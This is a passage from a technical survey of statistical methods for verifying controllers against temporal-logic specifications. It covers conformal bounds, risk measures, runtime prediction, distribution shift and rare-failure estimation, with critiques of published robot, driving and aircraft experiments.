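The 95% probability accounts for randomness in both the recorded batch and the new run. If many testers each recorded 100 runs, computed a bound and then carried out one more run, the bound would hold on that run for at least 95% of them on average. Lindemann and colleagues checked this in a simulation of a robot that locates two targets with noisy sensors. Over 500 repetitions, the bound on the sensor error held in 96.3% of cases with 100 calibration samples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000.

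A tester usually has only one batch of runs and wants to know how often future runs will satisfy the bound computed from it. This frequency varies from batch to batch, and for continuous scores it follows a beta distribution with parameters p and K + 1 − p. With 100 runs and δ = 0.05, its mean is 95.05% and its standard deviation is 2.1 percentage points. The frequency is below 95% for 44% of batches and below 90% for 2.4% of them. With 1,000 runs, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

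To get a guarantee for the batch already recorded, the tester can use the score at a higher rank. The score at rank k is too low only if K − k or fewer of the recorded runs came from the worst fraction δ of the distribution, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that. For 100 runs and δ = 0.05, this probability is 11.8% at rank 98 and 3.7% at rank 99. Rank 99, the second-worst run, therefore gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of A's future runs will have a robustness of −0.02 or better. For B, the corresponding bound is −2.0.

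This is the Clopper–Pearson calculation from the pass-rate test, applied to a rank instead of a count. Using the lowest observed robustness as the bound requires (1 − δ)^K ≤ α, the same condition that led to 299 runs for a threshold of 0.99. Suppose all 299 runs satisfy the specification and their lowest robustness is 0.1. The tester can then state, with 95% confidence, that at least 99% of runs have a robustness of 0.1 or more. With the same runs, the pass-rate test would show only that at least 99% satisfy the specification.

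With ranks, the tester also does not have to guess useful thresholds in advance, which the shifted specifications of the previous section required. The tester fixes the rank before the runs and obtains the threshold from their results.

### Every threshold at once

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band covers all thresholds together. For each number c, compute the fraction of N runs whose score is at most c. With probability at least 1 − α, the true probability is within

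√(ln(2/α) / (2N))

of that fraction for every c simultaneously. The half-width is the same as that of Okamoto's interval for a single threshold, so a tester who would have used Okamoto's bound gets all the other thresholds for nothing. Nobody has to choose a threshold or a rank beforehand.

The band is equally wide everywhere, which is a drawback in the tail, where exact methods are much tighter. With 100 runs and 95% confidence, its half-width is 0.136. All of A's runs have a robustness above −0.05, but the band gives a lower bound of only 0.864 on the probability of exceeding that value. Clopper–Pearson limits, with five thresholds chosen in advance, gave a lower bound of 0.955.

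A similar loss affects a simple correction in the survey, which raises the level 1 − δ by √(ln(1/α)/(2K)) before applying the conformal rule. For 100 runs that adds 0.122, which pushes a level of 0.95 past 1 and leaves no finite bound. The methods differ widely in how many runs they need before they give any finite bound at all:

| Method | Bound for 95% of runs | Bound for 99% of runs |
|---|---|---|
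| Conformal prediction, on average over batches | 19 | 99 |
| Exact ranks, 95% confidence | 59 | 299 |
| Conformal prediction with the simple correction, 95% confidence | about 640 | about 15,200 |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band, 95% confidence | 738 | 18,445 |

Exact ranks are the best choice when the tester wants a guarantee on a single bound for the batch in hand. The band is useful when the tester wants to see the whole distribution before deciding which part matters.

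### Value at risk

Such bounds can also be expressed as value at risk, a term from finance. If the loss of a run is minus its robustness, the value at risk at level β is the smallest number that the loss does not exceed with probability at least β. A negative value means that a safety margin remains. The rank methods above give upper bounds on the value at risk at level 1 − δ.

Lindemann, Matni and Pappas (2022), in *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes*, applied these risk measures to STL. They define risk by a run's distance to the nearest violating signal but compute it from the usual robustness. Robustness never exceeds that distance, so the computed risk is never lower than the true risk, for any risk measure that doesn't fall when every loss rises.

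The definition assigns distance 0 to every violating run, however badly it failed. The theorem's guarantee therefore covers safety margins but not the severity of violations. Robustness can understate that severity, so a positive value at risk may understate it too.

The choice of risk level can also change how trajectories compare. In their later paper on risk, Lindemann and colleagues reuse the delivery robot and its six trajectories, but make the positions of the two forbidden regions uncertain. They drew 15,000 samples and computed upper limits on the value at risk at 99% confidence. At level 0.9, three of the trajectories had almost the same value, about −0.25. At level 0.975, two of them had risen to about −0.085, while the third was still at −0.249, so only the third kept nearly the same margin in the rarer cases.

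A bound on a quantile does not limit how bad the runs beyond it can be. If A's worst run had missed the specification by 50 instead of 0.03, its bounds at ranks 96 and 99 would be the same. If the tester of A and B had chosen δ = 0.06, the rank would have been 95, where both controllers satisfy the specification, and the hundredfold difference between them would have disappeared. Lowering δ reduces the share of runs that may fall beyond the bound but requires more test runs. A bound that only one run in 1,000 may exceed requires at least 999 runs if the guarantee is to hold on average over batches, and 2,995 if it is to hold with 95% confidence.

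### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk, is the average loss over the worst fraction 1 − β of runs. Unlike a quantile, it reflects how bad those runs are. For A and B at β = 0.95, the sample estimate averages the five worst of 100 runs, giving an average robustness of −0.018 for A and −1.8 for B.

These averages are estimates without a guarantee, and a guarantee cannot be computed from the runs alone. Suppose that one run of A in 1,000 has a robustness of −100. A batch of 100 runs contains no such run 90% of the time, and the estimate then stays at −0.018. But such runs make up a fiftieth of the worst 5%, so they lower the true average by about 2. If their robustness were −1,000, they would lower it by about 20, and the recorded runs would look the same.

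A guarantee therefore needs a limit b on the largest possible loss, and this limit must come from outside the sample, for example from the dimensions of a room. Cleaveland and colleagues compute their bound from the sample distribution after moving a probability of √(ln(1/α)/(2N)) from the smallest losses to b. With 100 runs and 95% confidence, this probability is 0.122, which is more than the whole 5% tail, so the bound equals b. With 50,000 runs it is 0.0055, and the recorded losses make up most of the tail.

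Where the loss has no natural upper limit, Lindemann and colleagues suggest clipping it by replacing every value above b with b. The bound then holds for the clipped loss. But clipping brings back part of the problem that robustness was meant to solve, because a violation of size b counts the same as one ten times larger.

### Lane keeping in a driving simulator

Lindemann and colleagues compared four neural lane-keeping controllers in the CARLA driving simulator. The car took a double left turn at 20 km/h, starting up to 1 m off its path and up to 0.4 radians off its heading, with noise on the steering. Each controller completed 1,000 runs.

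Two of the controllers have access to the car's full state. One imitates an expert's steering commands, and the other uses a barrier function (a certificate of safety) learned from expert driving. The table gives their results on three of the five specifications. The risk columns contain upper bounds on the loss at 99% confidence, so lower is better.

| Specification | Controller | Satisfying runs | Mean loss | Value at risk, 0.85 | Value at risk, 0.95 |
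|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always within 2.25 m of the path | imitation | 97.5% | −0.248 | −0.168 | 0.462 |
| | barrier | 86.3% | −0.375 | 0.135 | 1.125 |
| Within 2.25 m after the first 10 s | imitation | 97.5% | −0.254 | −0.168 | 0.462 |
| | barrier | 100% | −0.810 | −0.944 | −0.794 |
| Turns back towards the path after straying 1.25 m | imitation | 100% | −0.517 | −0.58 | −0.13 |
| | barrier | 100% | −0.553 | −0.47 | −0.32 |

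On the first specification, the barrier controller has a better mean than the imitation controller because it usually stays closer to the path, but it has a worse tail because it strays further in its bad runs. On the second specification, which covers the time after the first 10 seconds, it never violates the limit and keeps a wide margin, so it must be straying while it recovers from a poor start. An engineer could use the imitation controller for the recovery and the barrier controller for steady driving.

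The third specification is the clearest case for looking at margins, because both controllers passed all 1,000 runs and a pass rate cannot rank them. The imitation controller looks better at level 0.85 and the barrier controller at level 0.95. (The formula combines a distance in metres with an angle in radians, so it is hard to say what a difference of 0.1 means physically.)

The published formula gives no finite limit at level 0.95, the last column. With 1,000 runs and 99% confidence, the half-width of the band is 0.0515, so the formula would require a sample fraction above 1. The figures in that column are presumably the worst recorded runs. They are still valid limits, since exact ranks would allow roughly the 35th-worst run at this level and confidence. But the reversal on the third specification then depends on very few runs. At level 0.9, where the formula works, the imitation controller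 is still ahead, with −0.54 against −0.44.

The bounds on expected shortfall were too loose to use. For the imitation controller on the first specification, they run from −2.354 to 1.436, which is wider than the possible range of the clipped losses. For the weakest controller, the upper bound is 2.776, even though losses were clipped at 1.25. Lindemann and colleagues dropped the measure for the other specifications.

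### A racing car and an underwater vehicle

Cleaveland and colleagues had far more runs, recording 50,000 for each of six neural controllers under each of three sensor models. They had trained the controllers to steer a one-tenth-scale car around a hallway corner using 21 laser distance readings. The sensor models were the one used in training, one that drops five random readings, and one learned from real sensor data. The table gives upper limits on the loss at level 0.9, with 95% confidence.

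| Controller | Value at risk, training sensor | Value at risk, dropped readings | Expected shortfall, dropped readings | Value at risk, learned sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.091 | 0.111 | 0.152 | 0.122 |
| 2 | −0.059 | 0.084 | 0.126 | 0.085 |
| 3 | −0.037 | 0.165 | 0.201 | 0.119 |
| 4 | −0.091 | 0.026 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| 5 | −0.067 | 0.041 | 0.095 | 0.080 |
| 6 | −0.050 | 0.030 | 0.078 | 0.055 |

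With dropped readings, controller 4 has the lowest value at risk but a higher expected shortfall than controllers 5 and 6, which means its bad runs are rare but severe. Under the learned sensor model, it falls to fourth place and controller 6 comes first. Cleaveland and colleagues take this as a sign that the extreme tail helps predict how a controller will perform in new conditions. Six controllers are too few to establish that, but the case shows that a quantile can miss tail behavior that matters when conditions change.

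Their formula for the value at risk uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band with the squared schedule described earlier for repeated checks, so the bound holds no matter how the tester decides when to stop. With 50,000 runs, the adjustment is small, since the method uses the sample quantile at 0.916 instead of 0.9.

The schedule loosens the limits much more for the second system, an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. Its specification lets the vehicle leave a given range of distances from the pipe if it returns within a set time. Cleaveland and colleagues recorded 5,000 runs of each of four controllers on a simplified model but only 300 on a detailed physics engine. At 300 runs the schedule adds 0.161 to the level, which raises it from 0.9 to above 1, so there is no finite limit. The published figures for the physics engine are therefore better read as estimates. On that engine,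 one controller has a value at risk of −6.0, well on the safe side, and an expected shortfall of 8.8. Exact ranks would have given a valid limit on the value at risk from the same 300 runs, at about the 22nd-worst run.

### Bounds for each region of starting conditions

One bound for all runs doesn't tell an engineer where the bad runs start. Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, predict the robustness from the starting conditions and other parameters of a run. They assume that a run is fully determined once its parameters are fixed, and proceed as follows:

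1. Draw parameter values from a region, simulate a run for each and compute its robustness.
2. Fit a surrogate model, a cheap formula that predicts robustness from the parameters, to half of the runs.
3. On the other half, compute the absolute prediction errors and take the one at the conformal rank. Call it d.
4. Find the lowest and highest predictions in the region, then subtract d from the lowest and add d to the highest.

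The robustness of a new run from the region falls in the resulting interval with probability at least 1 − δ. If the predictions range from 0.4 to 1.2 and d is 0.3, the interval is 0.1 to 1.5, which is entirely positive, so the region counts as safe. If the whole interval is negative, the region counts as unsafe. If it contains zero, the method splits the region and starts again on each part. A poorly fitting surrogate makes d larger and the interval wider, but the guarantee still holds.

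For the mountain car, the method labelled 88.7% of the starting region safe and 11.3% unsafe, with δ = 0.05 and 100 runs per region. Splitting where the surrogate's predictions were least certain produced 364 regions, and splitting at random produced 457. For a learned lane-keeping controller that had to settle near the centre of its lane, the method labelled 77.2% safe and 22.0% unsafe, and left 0.8% undecided. The method did worse on an F-16 autopilot meant to prevent collisions with the ground, where it labelled 96% of the region unsafe and agreed poorly with a dense grid of simulations. Qin and colleagues attribute this to a surrogate that could not fit the irregular pattern of failures.

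For an artificial pancreas, they used only 10 runs per region and write that the method can provide its guarantee with any number of samples. Half of those runs supply prediction errors, which gives five per region, but a 95% bound needs at least 19. With only five, the correct value of d is infinite, so the pancreas results, including four in which the whole region was found safe, have no guarantee at the stated level.

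Splitting causes another difficulty because the conformal guarantee is an average over all intervals, but the method keeps only those that exclude zero and tries again with the rest. If 5% of all intervals miss the new run and a fifth are entirely positive, up to a quarter of the positive ones could be misses. The problem resembles stopping a test as soon as its result is significant. Once the regions are final, an ordinary test on a fresh batch of runs from the part labelled safe would settle whether the label is justified.

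Qin and colleagues also compared their intervals with risk measures on an F-16 pull-up manoeuvre. They report that the two approaches disagreed about the safety of fewer than 5% of regions, but their tables support this only for 100 or more runs per region. With minus the robustness as the loss, the value at risk led to a different conclusion in 30 of 2,425 regions at 100 runs, and the expected shortfall did so in 61 of 2,485. At 50 runs, the disagreement reached 28% in one comparison. They estimated the value at risk by the sample percentile, without allowing for sampling error, so close agreement does not confirm that either method is right.

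### Predicting the margin during a run

A car that satisfies its specification with probability 0.99 may still fail on a given run, and the first few seconds of that run may already show this. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to bound the final robustness of a run still in progress.

The direct method uses a predictor, such as a recurrent neural network, that continues a run from its observed beginning. The tester takes K complete runs not used in training, cuts each off at time t, lets the predictor finish it and computes the robustness of the predicted version. The score is the predicted robustness minus the actual robustness, so a high score means the prediction was too optimistic. Let C be the score at the conformal rank. For a new run, the final robustness is at least the predicted robustness minus C,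 with probability at least 1 − δ. If the predicted robustness is 0.8 and C is 0.3, the run should end with a robustness of at least 0.5.

The indirect method first puts a region around each predicted future state and then takes the lowest robustness that any path through these regions could have. An engineer can see from the regions when the run might fail. But the guarantee requires every region to contain the true state in the same run, which takes more data. If the tester divides δ = 0.05 equally among 100 future steps, each step needs at least 1,999 calibration runs, compared with 19 in total for the direct method.

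In one example, a signal must stay between 0 and 3 from time 150 to time 250. Half of all runs satisfy this requirement, so a test before deployment can predict the outcome of a single run little better than chance. By time 100, the paths have separated enough to predict the outcome of the run in progress with much more confidence. The predictor doesn't depend on the specification, so changing the specification requires a new value of C but no retraining.

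Lindemann and colleagues point out that their probabilities are unconditional: the 95% is an average over all runs, not the probability for runs that began like the present one. Suppose 5% of runs begin with a skid and the predictor is always too optimistic after a skid. The guarantee can then hold exactly even though every failure follows a skid, when the driver most needs a warning. Calibrating separately on runs that begin with a skid would fix this, but it requires collecting enough of them. A monitor that repeats the prediction at many moments must also divide δ among them for the guarantee to cover all of them at once.

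### Fewer trials for comparing two robots

Graded scores also help when the aim is to find out which of two policies is better, especially on real robots, where 10 to 60 trials are typical. *Beyond Binary Success* introduces a sequential test for this, called N-SCORE, which works like the gambler in a confidence sequence. The tester scores each trial from 0 to 1 and starts with a wealth of one unit. After each pair of trials, the wealth is multiplied by

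1 + ξ · (r₁ − r₀)

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier trials. The tester declares the new policy better as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, and does so wrongly with probability at most α.

Suppose both policies fail a hard task every time, but the new one gets 90% of the way and the old one 40%. With pass-or-fail scores, every difference is zero, so the test never ends. With graded scores, each pair multiplies the wealth by 1.5 at the full stake, and after eight pairs it passes 20, the threshold for α = 0.05.

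The evaluation used data from more than 4,500 trials on real robots and 2,000 in simulation. N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard tests with a fixed number of trials, and up to 50% fewer than the best sequential tests for pass-or-fail outcomes. The savings depend on how much information the scores add beyond success or failure.

The test compares average scores, so it is poorly suited to rare, severe failures. To apply it to A and B, one could rescale robustness from [−3, 1] to [0, 1]. If satisfying runs have a robustness of 1 and violations follow the margins recorded earlier, the average scores differ by only 0.022, and even at the full stake the test would typically need about 250 pairs of runs to favour A. It can also favour the wrong policy for a safety-critical task, since a policy with slightly better typical runs and a few disastrous ones may have the higher average.

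## Where the runs come from, and when the guarantee lapses

Every guarantee described so far assumes that the tested runs and the future runs are independent draws from one distribution, and that the controller stays fixed. Lindemann and colleagues state both conditions in their survey. The tester cannot tell from the recorded runs whether these conditions will hold in future, and has to judge that from what is known about the system and its surroundings.

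### Controllers that change

Retraining changes the distribution over runs, so each new version needs a fresh test. Bensalem and colleagues count this repeated testing among the obstacles to guarantees, because engineers develop learned components iteratively.

The risks of wrong approval add up over successive versions, just as they do over several controllers tested at once. To keep the total risk at 5% over 12 releases with a threshold of 0.99, each test needs 546 runs without a violation instead of 299.

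A controller that keeps learning during use is harder to test because it changes after every run and each run depends on the earlier ones. One sound option is to treat a whole working life as a single run. The tester starts from the same trained network each time, lets it learn through 1,000 tasks, and counts the life as satisfying the specification only if every task met it. If 299 independent lives all satisfy the specification, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that more than 99% of lives would. That takes 299,000 tasks, so it is practical only in a simulator.

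Adaptive conformal prediction, which Lindemann and colleagues also describe, makes no assumption about the distributions but gives a weaker guarantee. It computes a new bound before each run t, using a failure probability δₜ that changes with experience:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target failure rate, γ is a step size, and eₜ is 1 if run t broke its bound and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a broken bound lowers δₜ by 0.0095 and a bound that holds raises it by 0.0005. If δₜ drops below zero, the method gives an infinite bound, which no run can break, so δₜ never falls below −0.0095. If δₜ starts at 0.05, summing the updates shows that at most 55 of 1,000 runs can break their bounds, however the controller or the weather changes. But all 55 could come in a row, for instance in the first week of snow, so the method gives no guarantee for the next run.

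### Runs that share their conditions

Suppose a car fails every run in fog, fog occurs on one morning in 20, and the car otherwise always satisfies its specification, so its satisfaction probability is 0.95. In 299 runs on 299 separate mornings, the chance of seeing no violation is about 1 in 5 million. If the tester instead splits the 299 runs into 23 on each of 13 mornings, the chance of seeing no violation is 51%, because that is the chance that all 13 mornings are clear. If they are all clear, the usual calculation wrongly gives a lower limit of 0.99 on the satisfaction probability.

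The tester can avoid this error by counting mornings instead of runs. Thirteen mornings without a violation support only the claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 79% of mornings would also have none. More runs per morning give more information about each morning but don't increase the number of mornings. The same applies to runs that share a robot, a road or a test driver.

### Conditions that someone chooses

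Bensalem and colleagues define a network's failure rate using its operational profile, the probability of each input in actual use. Testers often don't know this profile and sample starting states uniformly because that is easy.

A test result can still apply in use if the tester can bound how much the two distributions differ. If no starting state is more than three times as likely in use as in the test, and each starting state leads to the same distribution of runs in both, then failures are at most three times as likely in use. A satisfaction probability above 0.99 in the test then implies one above 0.97 in use. If some starting states occur in use but never in the test, no such bound exists.

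Weighted conformal prediction uses the same ratios to bound robustness. It weights each recorded score by how much more or less likely its starting conditions are in use than in testing. Lindemann and colleagues note that this avoids overly cautious bounds, but the tester has to know the ratios.

If an opponent picks the worst conditions, there is no probability to estimate, unless the opponent has a fixed strategy, which the tester can simulate as part of the environment.

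### A bound for distribution shift

Total variation distance measures how much two distributions differ. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same event. For distributions with densities P and Q,

TV = ½ ∫ |P(x) − Q(x)| dx

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcomes. Its definition covers the event that a run satisfies the specification, so if the distance between the distributions of tested runs and runs in use is at most ε, the satisfaction probability in use is at most ε lower than in testing.

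For example, if the satisfaction probability is 0.99 in the test and the distance is 0.05, the probability in use is at least 0.94. The failure rate could therefore rise from 1% to 6%. If 299 satisfying runs established the 0.99 bound with 95% confidence, the 0.94 bound holds with the same confidence. More test runs would raise the bound only slightly, because even a controller that never fails in the test is guaranteed a satisfaction probability of only 0.95 in use.

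A tester who wants to guarantee 0.99 in use despite a shift of 0.005 has to establish 0.995 in the test, which takes 598 runs without a violation. If the shift could be 0.01 or more, no number of runs is enough.

No tighter bound is possible if the tester knows only ε. If 5% of runs in use involve a condition that never occurred in the test, the controller might fail in all of those runs. But the bound is often far too pessimistic. In the earlier mountain-car example, a change of starting distribution lowers the satisfaction probability from above 0.999 to 0.95. The distance between the two starting distributions is about 0.98, so the bound alone allows a fall to about 0.02.

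### Robust conformal prediction

The same reasoning applies to guarantees on the margin. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, predict the final robustness of a run in progress when the system in use differs from the one that supplied the calibration runs. Their method covers a family of distances called f-divergences and generally requires solving small optimisation problems. For total variation, the formulas simplify to using δ − ε in place of δ. The bound is then the score at rank

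⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉

Ordinary conformal prediction at this stricter level covers a new run from the calibration distribution with probability at least 1 − δ + ε. The shift can lower that probability by at most ε, so it remains at least 1 − δ.

With the 100 runs each of controllers A and B from the earlier sections and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed robustness changes as follows:

| Shift ε | Rank | Robustness of A at least | Robustness of B at least |
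|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | −0.01 | −1.0 |
| 0.02 | 98 | −0.02 | −2.0 |
| 0.04 | 100 | −0.03 | −2.5 |
| 0.05 | none | no finite bound | no finite bound |

The minimum number of calibration runs grows from 19 without a shift to 33 at ε = 0.02 and 99 at ε = 0.04. Once ε reaches δ, no number of runs gives a finite bound, because the shift alone might account for all the failures the user tolerates.

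Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated F-16 that must stay at or above 60 feet from time 0 to time 105. They took a single flight and added independent noise to the altitude at each moment, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for the calibration runs and 3.5 feet for the test runs. At time 100, a neural network predicts the last five altitudes. They estimated that the distance between the two score distributions was at most 0.142, and they set δ to 0.2. With 2,000 calibration runs, the correction moves the bound from rank 1,601 to rank 1,885. In 50 repetitions with 100 test runs each, the corrected bound reached the intended coverage of 80% and the uncorrected one did not.

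The example works because it uses the distance between scores rather than between whole runs. By the data processing inequality, the distance between scores can't exceed the distance between whole runs, and here it is much smaller. The two noise distributions are about 0.07 apart for a single altitude reading. Over the 106 readings from time 0 to time 105, the distance grows to about 0.74, because many slightly noisier readings together make the difference easy to detect. That is far above δ = 0.2, so a tester who knew only the distance between whole runs would get no finite bound. But a distance measured on one score applies only to that score, so a new specification or predictor requires a new estimate.

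Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, extend the method to groups of drones, using a logic that adds spatial operators to STL. A formula can require, for example, that a drone always be within two communication links of another drone that is above a given height. The robustness of such a formula is still a single number for each run and drone, so the same rank rule applies. One shift they consider is a drone that deliberately departs from the normal control strategy.

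Both papers apply the correction to the direct and indirect methods described earlier. In the F-16 example, the indirect method reached 80% coverage even without the correction, because its bounds are more conservative.

### How anyone could know epsilon

Both papers estimate ε from runs of the shifted system. The 2025 paper fits smooth curves to the scores from each distribution, computes the distance between the curves, and takes the largest of three such estimates. The result has no confidence level, and smoothing can hide real differences, so it is not a guaranteed upper limit on the true distance.

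Estimating the distance also requires many runs from the system in use. In their 2023 study of a simulated robot arm, Zhao and colleagues used 800 runs from each distribution. A tester with 800 runs from the system in use could skip ε and calibrate directly on them. With exact ranks, 59 runs are enough to bound the robustness of 95% of runs with 95% confidence. Zhao and colleagues say they estimated the distance to validate their method, and that in practice ε is a safety parameter, as in robust control.

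Sometimes a tester can calculate ε from known differences in the inputs. The robot arm has to pick up a box, show it to a human inspector and put it down elsewhere, moving slowly when the box is near the inspector. In the calibration runs, the box starts at a random point in a square with sides of 20 cm. In the test runs, the square is shifted 1 cm along both axes. The two squares overlap in 90.25% of their area, so the distance between the starting distributions is 0.0975. If nothing else differs, the distance between the distributions of runs is no larger, so the tester can bound it without running the shifted system. However, Zhao and colleagues kept only runs that put the box down near its target. This selection can change the distance and excludes failed grasps from the guarantee.

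A tester may also know how often a new condition occurs. If a warehouse robot will meet wet floors in at most 3% of runs and the other runs are like those in the test, ε is at most 0.03, even if nobody has tested the robot on a wet floor.

Total variation is a poor measure when every run changes slightly. If a simulated robot always starts at 0.500 m and the real one always starts at 0.501 m, the distance is 1, although the runs may be almost identical. Lindemann and colleagues mention versions of robust conformal prediction for other distances, such as the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far outcomes have moved, but the tester still has to find an upper bound on that distance.

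When ε is unknown, the most useful figure to report is the largest shift for which the conclusion still holds. If the application requires a satisfaction probability of 0.95 and the test established 0.99, that shift is 0.04. Readers who know the deployment conditions can then judge whether a larger shift is likely.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real runs

A tester who has some real runs can measure the simulator's error instead of assuming a limit on it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, from October 2025, presents a method for this called SureSim. The tester draws many environments from the distribution of interest, simulates all of them, and picks some at random for real trials. The estimate of the real average score is

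average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

Suppose the robot passes 90% of all simulated runs. In 60 environments tested both ways, it passes 53 times in simulation and 48 times in reality. The average difference is −5/60, or −0.083, so the real robot's estimated pass rate is 0.817. The interval stays valid even if the simulator is biased in either direction, because the paired runs measure the bias.

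The method helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. If both scores have the same variance, their correlation has to exceed 0.5. Otherwise, subtracting the simulated score adds more noise than it removes.

The experiments used a real robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the tests measured how well it handled other objects. Each object's score was an average over five starting positions, so 60 objects correctly counted as 60 draws, not 300. The score gave partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp.

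| Policy and test | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, five positions | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | none |

For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulated objects reduced the average width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. For π0, a general-purpose model that the researchers had trained further on seven objects, simulation brought no benefit when they left out the hardest starting position, because the real results then varied too little for the simulator to predict the remaining differences.

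Adding simulations narrows the interval only up to a point, because the uncertainty about the simulator's error depends on the number of real trials. The proof of validity assumes that all environments come from one distribution, but in the experiments the extra simulated objects came from a separate library, which the researchers filtered to resemble the real objects. If the library's objects are easier to grasp than the real ones, the 60 pairs can't correct for that difference.

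For high thresholds, the method can't replace real runs at all. If a robot fails in 1% of real runs and never in simulation, the chance of seeing no failure in fewer than 299 real runs is above 5%. Data with no failures would look exactly like data from a perfect robot, so any method that approved the robot on such data would break the 5% limit, no matter how many simulated runs it used. A tester can use fewer real runs only by assuming something about the simulator, such as a limit on ε.

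### Rare failures

A controller that fails on average once in a million runs has a 37% chance of completing a million runs without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. Estimating a failure probability that small with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million runs, of which about 100 would fail.

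Importance splitting reduces this number by spending more computation on runs that come close to failing. It uses robustness as a ladder. For a car that must always keep a safe distance, the levels could be robustness values of 10 m, 5 m, 2 m and so on down to 0, where the violation begins. The procedure is:

1. Start 1,000 runs and continue each until its robustness falls to the first level or the run ends.
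2. Record the fraction that reached the level, and discard the others.
3. Copy the saved states of the runs that reached it until there are 1,000 again, and continue each copy with fresh random disturbances.
4. Repeat for the next level, and multiply all the recorded fractions at the end.

If there are six levels and a tenth of the runs at each stage reach the next level, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, from about 6,000 partial runs. Under ideal conditions, with independent runs at every level, the standard error is about 23% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for the same precision.

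The method requires a simulator that can save and restore its state, so it doesn't work on a physical robot. It also requires randomness during the run. If only the starting state is random, as in the mountain-car study, all copies of a run continue identically, and the tester has to vary the starting states instead.

How well robustness measures a run's progress towards failure also depends on the specification. For an "always" formula, the lowest robustness so far never rises as the run continues, so it shows how close the run has come to a violation. For an "eventually" formula, a run fails only when the deadline passes, and its robustness before then may be a poor guide to whether it will fail. In that case, the tester needs another measure.

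### The figures for SENTIL

SENTIL, the monitoring tool that Quansah and Bonnah presented in May 2026, includes an adaptive version of splitting, which chooses the levels while it runs. For a collision-avoidance scenario with a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, they report that it took 8.3 seconds, compared with 4,200 seconds for plain sampling.

That comparison changes the hardware as well as the method, since splitting ran on a GPU and plain sampling on a CPU. In the tool's other benchmarks, which use 100,000 samples each, the GPU was sometimes slower than the CPU and sometimes more than 550 times faster. The hardware alone could therefore explain much of the speed-up. Quansah and Bonnah also don't report how accurate the two estimates were. A fair comparison would measure how long each method takes to reach the same accuracy.

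Their figures for the smallest probability the tool can handle don't agree. They recommend splitting for probabilities below 10⁻⁶ and report the collision example at 10⁻⁷, but they also write that the tool resolves probabilities as low as 2.01 × 10⁻⁶, using 54 levels. That value is about 20 times the collision figure and above the range where they recommend splitting. The figures may come from different experiments. It is safest to treat 2.01 × 10⁻⁶ as the smallest estimate for which they describe the calculation, and 10⁻⁷ as needing further evidence.

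Plain sampling could check the larger figure. At a failure probability of 2.01 × 10⁻⁶, 50 million runs would contain about 100 failures. If the simulation ran as fast on the graphics processor as the tool's other benchmarks, the runs would take two to six minutes.

Splitting also loses the exact confidence guarantees of plain sampling. Copied runs share a history, so they are not independent, and a Clopper–Pearson interval computed from them would be too narrow. Quansah and Bonnah give no error bound for splitting, and the coverage tests described earlier apply only to their intervals for plain sampling.

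A weaker guarantee remains if the tester fixes the levels beforehand, because the estimate is then correct on average over many repetitions. Choosing the levels from the same runs can introduce a small bias, depending on the algorithm. The tester can repeat the whole procedure independently, perhaps 30 times, and compute an interval from the spread of the results. That interval relies on the normal approximation, so its confidence level is approximate.

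The approximation can fail badly if the levels don't capture a second route to failure. Suppose collisions that develop gradually have a total probability of 10⁻⁷, while a sensor fault in the first second of one run in 100,000 always causes a crash. In batches of 1,000 starting runs, 99% contain no such fault, so their estimates are about 100 times too low. There is a 74% chance that all 30 repetitions miss the fault, in which case their estimates would be similar but wrong. Thirty thousand starting runs are too few to find the fault reliably, however many copies the method makes later.

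Even a perfect estimate at this scale applies only to the simulator. If the simulated failure probability is 10⁻⁷ and the simulated and real runs differ by a total variation distance of 10⁻⁵, the real failure probability could be about 100 times higher. Confirming a distance this small would take at least as many real runs as measuring the failures directly. Engineers can still use splitting to compare two designs in the same simulator, and they can study the runs that reach the last level to see how failures develop.
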